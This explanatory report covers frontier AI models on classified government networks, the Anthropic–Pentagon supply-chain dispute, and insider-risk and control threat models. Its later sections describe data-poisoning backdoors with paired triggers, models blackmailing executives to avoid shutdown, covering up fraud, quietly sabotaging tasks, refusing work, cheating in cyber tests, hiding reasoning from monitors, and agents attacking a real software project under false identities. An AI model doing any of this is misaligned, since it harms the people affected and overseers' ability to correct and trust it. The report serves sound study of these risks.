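# Alignment and control of frontier AI models on classified government networks

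## Classified networks and the frontier models running on them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all run on such models, and most people use them over the internet, with the models running on computers that their developers own or rent. Since about 2025, governments, especially the US government, have also been installing frontier models on classified networks, which are government computer networks that hold secret or more restricted information and are closed to anyone without clearance. Some of these models answer questions, while others search files, run software and carry out tasks with several steps on their own.

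Deploying a frontier model on a classified network limits who can study it. University groups and independent institutes have spent years testing the public versions of these models and publishing their findings, but they cannot run tests on classified networks. Only a few people can, all of them employed by the deploying government or its contractors, and much of what they learn is classified.

### Networks, Impact Levels and air gaps

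The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) runs several networks. IBTimes UK names three of them in *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. NIPRNet is unclassified and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries classified information and JWICS carries top-secret material. Both are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet.

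Cloud systems have their own grade, the Impact Level (IL). IL5 permits sensitive unclassified data, which is not legally secret but is withheld from the public. IL6 permits data classified up to secret. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) describes IL7, the next level up, as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. These levels specify what data a system may hold and how well it must protect that data. They don't assess the behaviour of a model running on the system. A model could run on an IL6 system that meets every security requirement and still misreport the contents of the files it reads.

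How much the developer can see and change depends on whether its employees can work on the system and what the contract lets them do there. If the government runs a copy of a model on its own sealed machines, the developer sees no questions, answers or logs unless somebody carries them out, and a new version arrives only when government staff bring it in. If the model instead runs in a classified cloud, in data centres that a company such as Microsoft or Amazon operates for secret work, developer employees who hold clearances may be able to install updates, adjust filters and investigate faults from the inside. Such a cloud can be just as cut off from the public internet as the government's sealed machines.

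Public evidence on where a given system falls is scarce, and the best of it comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, brought in 2026 over the Pentagon's decision to exclude its products. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, after deployment. The court still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. A developer may therefore have no access to the running copy but still shape the next one. Without that access, the developer also cannot monitor the model.

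### Developer, deployer, agent, alignment, control

The developer trains the model, and the deployer, here a government body, runs it for its own work. When an officer asks an OpenAI model a question on a secret network, OpenAI is the developer and the Pentagon is the deployer. Other firms often stand between the two. Claude, for example, came onto classified networks as part of a toolkit from the software company Palantir for Maven, a military intelligence and targeting platform.

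An agent is a model that uses software tools to take a series of actions with little or no human input between steps. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes one from the Army's 101st Airborne Division. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that his team built it alongside the soldiers at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and that it cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

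A model is aligned when it pursues what its developer and deployer intend, and misaligned when it pursues something else. The same MeriTalk report describes a hypothetical case in which an organization gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records and deployment plans, and asks which units will struggle with readiness over the next 60 days. If the model names the wrong units because the records are out of date, it has made a mistake. A misaligned model could give an officer the same wrong list in pursuit of its own goal, such as keeping an operation from going ahead.

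The developer and deployer in this definition may want different things. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026) mentions evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency. If Anthropic intended Claude to decline such questions, the model did what its developer wanted but not what the agency wanted. If nobody intended it, the refusal was a fault, and Anthropic later resolved the problems of this kind that the government raised. Cases are harder when a model does something neither party wants and neither notices.

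Control means measures that prevent serious harm even if the model is misaligned. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot program that uses AI to manage the classification of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). As a control, such a program might require a qualified officer to approve every downgrade in classification before a document leaves the network. This would work whatever the model was trying to do, provided the officer actually read the document.

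### The record of deployment

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, but the military was already using Claude by then, and sources disagree on when that use began. The federal appeals court in Washington put the start in 2024, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's own court petition puts it in March 2025, under a government-specific usage policy, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The earlier date may refer to use through contractors such as Palantir and the later one to a direct arrangement, but that is a guess.

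On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows". (The office has since been renamed the Superintelligence Office, with no change of mission, according to UA.News in *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*.) The contracts became public only after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, in which the four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Those prototypes became the basis of the tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

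Early in 2026 the Pentagon began extending the agreements to classified networks. On 23 February, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems for all lawful purposes, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk*. OpenAI announced an agreement on 28 February. The company says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

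The largest step followed on 1 May 2026, when the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight were to deploy their technology at both IL6 and IL7, for "lawful operational use". Some of these companies train models, while Microsoft and Amazon largely provide the infrastructure that other companies' models run on. Emil Michael, the under secretary who heads research and engineering, also spoke of a new effort to use open-source models, which matters for oversight because a government can run an openly published model without its developer's involvement. When the agreements were announced, some of the companies were still finalizing the details, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense.

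### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was missing from the list because it disagreed with the Pentagon over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted every AI contract to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use but would accept only legal limits. It also said that a model that refused to cooperate during an operation could lead to deaths. Anthropic held to its position on 26 February 2026, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that its products were a supply chain risk.

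The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). That period ended at the start of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors, that everything on Maven had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He is the only source for the 90% figure (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026), and nobody outside the department can check what total it refers to. When CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for war activities, supply chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).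 His answer did not rule out other uses. In May Breaking Defense had noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

The courts have split. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the Pentagon's designation under one statute, finding that it punished Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a second designation under a different law. That law defines supply chain risk more widely, and the majority read it as not requiring hostile intent by the supplier, while the dissenting judge would have required it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not ruled by 20 November.

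The majority in the September ruling concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not touch the model after deployment, according to *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a summary published by Mondaq. That reasoning applies well beyond Anthropic, since it implies that a deployer may reasonably worry about dispositions that training has left in a model. The Pentagon responded by changing suppliers, but it did not train the replacement models either. A supplier's willingness to sign an "all lawful uses" clause is evidence about the supplier, but rather weak evidence about the model.

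### GenAI.mil and the unclassified side

Many of the usage figures in circulation come from GenAI.mil, a platform that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for unclassified work. It offered Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 added Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By July it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). These figures are easy to mistake for use on classified networks because the War Department included an earlier one, 1.3 million, in its May announcement about those networks.

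That announcement also said that GenAI.mil users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. The number is somewhat doubtful, because in September an official with access to the platform told Vincent that he could not build agents there or connect other software to the models. Access may have differed between offices, or the count may include much simpler things, such as a chatbot with a stored set of instructions. Either way, the count does not measure how many systems act on their own, and it cannot be used to estimate how many do so at IL6 or IL7.

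### Other states

Public information about other governments mostly concerns partnerships and infrastructure. In September 2025, Google Cloud announced a £400 million contract with the UK Ministry of Defence for a cloud cut off from the public internet. Such a cloud can host Google's models, but the contract alone does not show that a frontier model is processing secret British data. In China, procurement notices and research papers from 2025 mention military uses of models from the developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers produced by training that make up a model, so a military unit could copy a model onto a closed network without the company's help or knowledge. It has not been established which Chinese networks run these models, or whether any of those networks are classified.

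According to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command*, Anthropic has worked with Australia's Office of National Intelligence and the US Central Intelligence Agency since at least late 2023. OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Such partnerships do not necessarily involve a model on a classified network, so counting them as deployments would be a mistake.

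### What the public record leaves out

The United States is the best documented case, but even there the record consists mainly of announcements and contracts. The Pentagon did not say in May when the models would become available on the classified networks or what it was paying. It also did not make clear which products it had bought (SiliconANGLE, 2026). NVIDIA, for example, sells chips and development tools but also publishes language models. There is no public list of which models and versions run on which networks.

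The larger gap concerns permissions. A model that can search a whole archive, run code, send messages or alter records can do much more harm than one that can only summarize documents an analyst pastes into a window, where the main risk is a bad summary. Both would appear in a press release as an AI capability at IL6. An outsider judging the risk would need to know what each model can read, what it can change, which steps require a person's approval and who keeps the logs. Senator Warren's office complained in a July letter to the department (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails and had not told Congress or the public how it uses these tools.

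Released documents can be hard to interpret. The Pentagon released an expanded OpenAI contract with a clause that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this and says the document was an early draft. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the records request covered only final contracts, and that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later. Months after the deal, the public could not tell whether the clause was in force.

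The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials building ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems operationally, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The division that promotes the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had permission to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February, as KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and they included target recognition and surveillance tools that may have little in common with a general-purpose model.

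Developers know their models best, and the 2025 contracts called for them to give the Pentagon "risk forecasting" exercises, according to passages reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that the companies have the foresight the contracts attribute to them. Even a good forecast concerns models in general or future models, so it cannot replace examining the copy already running on a classified network, with that network's data and permissions. The developer may be unable to examine that copy, outside researchers certainly cannot, and the deployer may lack the staff or methods, so it is unclear who can find out how the model behaves there.

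## How a misaligned model could cause harm inside a government network

Few people outside the government can watch a model at work on a classified network, so much of the public case for concern rests on threat analysis. An analyst works out which harms are possible from what a system can reach, what it is able to do and what would stop it, much as security officers do with employees. Threat analysis can establish that a route to serious harm exists, but not how often a model would take it.

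### The insider-risk argument

Insider risk is the risk that someone with authorized access harms the organization, deliberately or not. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum published in June 2026 by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, argues that AI models now pose this risk too. Three of its four authors work at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

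The argument that a misaligned model could cause harm starts with the access models have. The Pentagon has models at IL6 and IL7, and it lets agents built by its own staff work at IL5. The National Security Agency reportedly uses limited-release models to look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems. US guidance also counts a "special understanding" of an organization as a form of access, and a model that has searched an agency's systems for weaknesses would have something like that understanding.

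A model's access to a network is harmful only if the model can also act against its organization's wishes. The paper relies on experiments in which models showed early forms of this behaviour, and it matches each form with a harm that US security rules already cover when people cause it.

| Harm | A human case | Matching behaviour in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, sent intelligence reports and diplomatic cables to an online outlet | Covertly reporting information to outsiders, or blackmailing someone with it |
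| Sabotage | Terry Childs, a network engineer, denied San Francisco control of part of its own network | Tampering with a task or a system |
| Theft | Harold Martin, a contractor, kept classified material at his home | Copying its own weights to another computer |

Blackmail doesn't fit neatly into the leak category, since a threat to disclose something is not yet a disclosure. The paper also lists behaviours that do no damage in themselves but make damage worse, such as secretly gaining access to a restricted tool, lying about past actions or disabling oversight. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who passed secrets to Moscow, escaped detection for about two decades.

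Pistillo and colleagues do not consider what an air gap changes. A model on a sealed network cannot email a journalist, so a leak needs a person or an approved transfer to carry the material out. The model also cannot copy itself to a computer on the internet, though it might reach other machines on the same network. The air gap does not prevent sabotage, because the model can already reach the files and systems. An article in Small Wars Journal describes AI systems on Pentagon networks as "epistemic actors" that determine which data count as valuable and present commanders with options. A model in that position could commit sabotage just by leaving something out of a summary.

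Most US insider-risk policies refer to "a person" or "personnel" because their drafters had only people in mind. The programs that vet, monitor and remove staff may therefore not cover models, and the authors suggest that models could pose a higher risk than staff for this reason. Software on a classified network still needs a security authorization, and agencies already monitor user activity there. But models seem to have no equivalent of the clearance decision, in which an official judges whether a particular individual should have access at all.

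### How a model differs from a human insider

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. This is fair as a statement about kinds of harm, since a corrupted file does the same damage whether a person or a model corrupted it. The standard is also easy to meet, because the official definition includes unwitting harm and so covers a careless clerk as well as a spy. A model that merely makes mistakes would qualify. In their conclusion, they go further and write that models "have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel". Their evidence does not support that claim, and several differences between models and people matter for how an agency should protect itself.

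Hanssen was one man, but an agency may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same faults from training. Two human analysts who check each other's work bring different habits and blind spots, while two copies of a model may overlook the same document for the same reason. *Off Target* (Withers et al., 2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that a single model family could become a single point of failure if it dominated national security work. Shared faults also have an advantage, because an agency that finds a fault in one copy has found it in all of them.

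Fear of prison and concern for their careers and families can deter people from causing harm. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) considers insiders at AI companies a moderately likely source of attacks on models, and notes that severe legal penalties deter some of them. A model faces no comparable penalty. The closest equivalent is shutdown or replacement, and in some laboratory scenarios the prospect of replacement prompted the model to misbehave. However, a foreign intelligence service cannot recruit a model by exploiting personal weaknesses such as gambling debts. Clearance investigators look for weaknesses of this kind, so most of their questions do not apply to a model. A model's background is its training, which the developer knows far more about than the deployer does.

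An agency can discipline an employee or revoke a clearance. A developer can retrain a model, but CNAS describes research in which hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. The deployer usually cannot retrain the model but can replace it. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Hegseth asked for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Under that schedule, no version would be in use for long, and the department would keep giving access to new models with no record of use there.

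A model's biggest advantage over a person is that it can be tested more thoroughly. Before a model sees any secrets, a tester can put it through the same temptation a thousand times with small variations, which nobody can do with a job applicant. How informative the results are depends on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. The comparison with a human insider therefore supports deciding deliberately what a model may access, but it is a poor guide to which safeguards will work.

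### Misalignment and unreliability

Armed forces have a long history of unreliable software. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a missile at Dhahran, and 28 American soldiers died. Engineers could trace that failure through the program's rules, but they cannot do this with a frontier model, whose behaviour comes from as many as trillions of learned numbers. This opacity makes any fault harder to find, and CNAS argues that misalignment causes additional, distinct problems.

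Improving a targeting system will reduce the misses that happen because it isn't good enough, but if it has learned to pick out the wrong targets, a better version will hit more of them.

Misalignment can also pass unnoticed in testing. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin at the end of an obstacle course. The coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and still went right. It had learned the wrong goal, and no test with the coin in its usual place could have exposed this. In another experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. If trainers reward a model for intelligence assessments that look rigorous, it might similarly learn to produce work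 that only looks rigorous.

The errors also accumulate differently. An imperfect logistics program wastes some fuel, and its users can correct for that, whereas a misaligned one consistently pushes toward the wrong objective and may counteract attempts to correct it. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because the agent that ran past the coin wasn't concealing anything, and a user who saw only the result would have called it a bug.

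CNAS says misalignment may be more likely in national security work, partly because war produces situations unlike anything in training, and adversaries try to create them. Those are the situations in which a wrongly learned goal becomes apparent. Training data also contain many stories about military AI turning on its operators, and there is some evidence that such fiction influences how models behave.

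The work also requires conduct that developers normally train models to avoid. Suppose a model helps plan a deception operation and also briefs the commander who ordered it. It must invent convincing falsehoods for the enemy while telling the commander only the truth. It may also have to withhold a report from an officer who lacks clearance but disclose it in full to an auditor. Training a model to be honest with everyone is simpler than training it to deceive only with authorization. The danger is that the model also becomes secretive with people from whom it should hide nothing.

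These arguments are stronger for some government work than for others. Summarizing personnel files on a secret network is much like summarizing them for a bank, whereas battle planning is very different from anything a commercial customer asks for. CNAS itself notes that research into whether military settings make misaligned behaviour more likely is limited, so the claim remains a plausible hypothesis.

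### Deliberately poisoned models

Training can go wrong by accident or because an attacker sabotages it. A model that secretly serves an attacker is misaligned in the ordinary sense. Banerjee and Aarne examine how an attacker could produce such a model. The main method is data poisoning, in which the attacker plants material in the model's training data. This may create a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger activates it.

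An attacker can poison public data without access to the developer. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, and users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest frontier models are far bigger, so it is unclear whether the finding applies to them. An attacker with access inside the company could poison the smaller private datasets used in later training, with more control over the outcome. Such an attacker might also replace the finished model with a compromised one. The developer could detect the swap by checking the model file against a recorded fingerprint.

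Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an attacker could make a backdoor require two triggers at once, such as signs of American software and a government-related phrase that never occurs in the developer's own tests. Classified networks are full of material the developer has never seen, so such a trigger would be especially hard for it to find. An air gap would not necessarily keep the trigger out, because intelligence agencies collect foreign documents and messages and bring them onto their networks for analysis. An adversary who knew of a backdoor could write the trigger into something it expected them to collect.

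The paper's most serious case is a model with a secret loyalty, which would work for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. At the start of 2026, the paper judged that models still lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation for this, but might acquire them soon. It considers states the most likely attackers. Defending the supply chain against them would reduce the risk of poisoning, but not the risk of misalignment that arises in ordinary training without an attacker.

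### When a developer's rules conflict with a lawful order

Pentagon officials also see a risk in the values a developer builds into a model, a concern that has little to do with poisoning. In March 2026 Michael told CNBC that Claude would "pollute" the supply chain because it had a "different policy preference" built into it. He said this could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. He was referring to Claude's constitution, which Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* reports he called the model's "soul". The constitution is a document of more than 20,000 words on the model's values and character, and its main author, Amanda Askell, discussed it with Lawfare.

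Contractual rules and a model's dispositions are different, but they have often been conflated in the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's favour, found that the usage policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the department used the model. Claude Gov assigned risk scores to users' requests, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the feature could not block anything. So if an official broke the contract, the model would resist only if its training had given it a similar rule.

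An order can be lawful and still break an AI developer's rules. Suppose an intelligence agency orders an agent to combine purchased location records with the agency's files and rank several hundred thousand Americans for further attention. The agency's lawyers have approved the order, but the developer's rules forbid mass surveillance of Americans because, as Anthropic argued in its negotiations with the Pentagon, AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

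The agent might openly refuse a task. The developer would call this aligned because it trained the model to behave that way, but the agency would call it misaligned. The agency loses time, but it knows the work hasn't been done and can give it to staff or another model. During a military operation there may be no time for that, so the Pentagon treats refusal as a danger to life. Steptoe explains that the appeals court in Washington accepted this concern as reasonable.

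The evidence of actual refusals is thin, however. The incident the government cited most often took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. The California judge found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency thought the limits malicious or even negligent. Steptoe also mentions government evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. That evidence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statement in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

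The agent might object openly instead of refusing, by recording its concern and asking for confirmation before it carries out the order. Many agencies would tolerate this and some would welcome it, much as they would if a conscientious analyst did the same. A developer that regards the rule as absolute would be dissatisfied, because the surveillance would still go ahead.

If the agent secretly passes the files to a journalist or to someone in Congress, the agency would call the agent misaligned, and the act would count as a leak under the mapping by Pistillo and colleagues. The developer would very probably agree, because a rule against taking part in surveillance does not require the model to expose it. Human employees have official channels for reporting wrongdoing, but the rules for those channels were written for people and do not settle whether a model may use them.

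Finally, the agent could accept the order and quietly do it badly, by omitting records or ranking people carelessly while reporting that the work is complete. Both the agency and the developer would call this misaligned, even if the developer agreed with the agent about surveillance. This is the hardest case to recognize, because each omission looks like an ordinary mistake. It would also damage trust in the agent's other work, since the agency could not tell which earlier reports were honest. Some developers now assess how well their models could undermine government decisions in this way.

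The two parties disagree mainly about open refusal, the easiest of these behaviours to see, and about who should decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the state, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of a mission-critical system creates uncertainty in operations. Seventeen former national security officials disagree in a brief reported in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, arguing that developers will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to exclusion.

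Pressure to remove refusals might also create a technical problem. CNAS warns that if buyers penalize a model for troubling thoughts in its written reasoning, developers may train the model to stop writing them down without changing what it does. Similarly, a model trained never to refuse may have lost its reluctance, or it may only have stopped expressing it. Nobody has shown that this happens in government models, but a buyer who asks for fewer refusals should want to know whether the reluctance is gone or just hidden.

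### Error, misuse and the charge of speculation

Sceptics have a good case that these scenarios are speculative and that ordinary mistakes, or misuse by officials, deserve attention first. CNAS reports that misaligned behaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in deployed systems, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that behaviour in artificial tests may not carry over to real use. The surveillance dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about misuse. A model that followed its deployer's orders perfectly would make mass surveillance easier, so aligning models more closely with the deployer does not protect against it.

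Sceptics are probably right that ordinary model errors are more common than harm from misalignment. Models make mistakes every day, while there is no publicly confirmed case of a misaligned model seriously harming a classified network. The lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety, though, because an agency that discovered one would very likely classify it. An agency might also fail to discover a case, because staff who expect random errors correct them one at a time and have no reason to check whether the errors all favour the same outcome.

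These priorities also overlap. Requiring a person's approval protects against a confused model as well as a hostile one, and good logs help expose misuse by people. The priorities differ in the testing they require. Measuring average accuracy can reveal a model that is often wrong, but a model that gives wrong answers only when they serve a hidden goal may score very well. How much effort that possibility deserves depends on the model's permissions. Even a small probability of a hidden goal would be too high to ignore in an agent that can alter targeting data without approval.

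### The risk of moving too slowly

The Pentagon's leaders see delay as a greater danger. Michael has complained that the department historically used AI too little (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). In his January strategy for the Department of War, Hegseth describes military AI as a race and tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". One of the strategy's projects is to develop agents for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that ends in an attack.

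There are serious reasons to deploy quickly. If a rival finds targets in minutes and American forces need hours, soldiers may die because their own side held back a system for testing. Wide use also reveals faults that laboratory testers would not think to look for, and frequent updates let the department replace a bad model quickly. Hegseth made rapid trial and correction part of the plan, asking for feedback from operators within days.

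However, people can only learn from failures they notice, so the method suits software that crashes or gives obviously wrong answers much better than a model that quietly skews its reports. The strategy also contains no estimate of either risk, and CNAS points out that it does not define alignment. Hegseth may have been referring to hidden goals in models, or only to refusals and political bias, and how the risk of misalignment compares with the risk of delay depends on which he meant.

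CNAS shares the department's sense of urgency but argues that alignment research makes faster adoption possible. As models improve, commanders will want to give them more data and authority, but will be able to do so only as far as they trust the models. Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, lists testing and certification alongside "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. If the board waived tests of how models behave, the department would lose one of its few ways of learning how much risk it had accepted.

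## Experiments on public models in simulated offices and military settings

Researchers without a clearance can test the public versions of these models in mock-ups. In a typical experiment, they give a model a job in a fictional workplace with emails, files and software tools, and design the scenario so that the model could finish the job or protect itself by doing something its operators would not want. They run the scenario many times and count how often the model does this. The early mock-ups were invented companies, but by 2026 some were whole simulated computer networks. In July of that year, one test reached real people on the internet.

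### Invented companies

The best known of these experiments is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2025. As CNAS describes it, the researchers let leading models read and send email in a simulated company. The models faced either a threat of shutdown or a conflict between their goals and the company's directives. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive was having an affair and could use this to prevent its shutdown, and leading models regularly resorted to blackmail.

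An agent on a classified network might also read internal correspondence, and if the Pentagon fields new models within 30 days of release, as Hegseth wants, that correspondence will often mention the agent's replacement. But the researchers accept that a model in real use would be unlikely to encounter so many strong cues to misbehave at once. Few offices would have news of a model's shutdown and compromising material about an executive in the same batch of email.

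In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues examined scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's operators do not share, and training meant to prevent it. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a paper on agents in a simulated company, criticizes the design of their corporate scenarios. Nearly all of these scenarios test whether a model will disobey its instructions by deceiving the company or breaking the law. In the two exceptions, the model can secretly report evidence of illegal activity to the authorities, Chinese in one and American in the other, and Schoen and colleagues do not specify what it should do. An intelligence agency would have to decide that before using such a test, because it would treat secret reporting as a leak whatever the motive.

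*I must delete the evidence* reverses the conflict by setting the company's interest against the law. According to its subtitle, the agents explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime, and the paper argues that there is a gap in how developers train for alignment. A test for disloyalty would miss this fault, because an agent that hid an official's abuses on a classified network would look loyal to everyone in that official's office. Auditors would never see the evidence they needed.

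The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models, got a more reassuring result. It tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. The test used 270 scenarios built from eight real research codebases, according to AI Tech Connect. A summary by Nexairi Mentis reports no confirmed sabotage, though two of the Claude models frequently refused to do the work, and AISI attached significant caveats to its method. Even if a model misbehaves in none of 270 independent trials, its true rate of misbehavior could still be about 1%, which would be high for an agent that carries out thousands of tasks a day.

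### Cheating in cyber tests

The experiments set in invented companies depend on a dramatic temptation, but AISI also found misbehaviour in ordinary capability tests that weren't designed to provoke it. In these tests, a model has to hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of letters and numbers, and rules define which systems it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is out of scope or that the rules forbid.

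AISI had a second model read the full record of each run, including the tested model's written reasoning, and flag any cheating. It checked this monitor against cases its staff had found by hand. Because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats its figures as minimums. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates for all five models: GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

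More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. The difficulty of the task probably matters too. In the most extreme case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it, and one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against weaker security. Impossible tasks are common in large organizations. For example, an analyst may ask an agent for a report from a database that the agent has no permission to open.

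The study also undermines two easy ways of checking on a model, asking it what it did and reading the reasoning it writes as it works. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Some models did consider whether an action would break the rules, and then took it.

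AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that the models intended to deceive, and some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. The behavior is still a problem for any deployer who cannot easily verify results, and AISI names military decision-making as an area where unintended actions could be very harmful. A staff officer who receives a finished plan, for example, may never learn which shortcuts the model took to produce it.

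### Attacks on real people during a test

Days after AISI published those findings, one of its tests went wrong. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026, all on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents access to the live internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

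In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model available only to approved organizations, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the volunteer in charge, who refused to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

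That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%, and 1 of Sol's 35. The runs influenced one another, so these are not rates across independent trials. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most statistics on model behaviour assume that runs are independent, an assumption that would fail on any network where many copies of a model share files.

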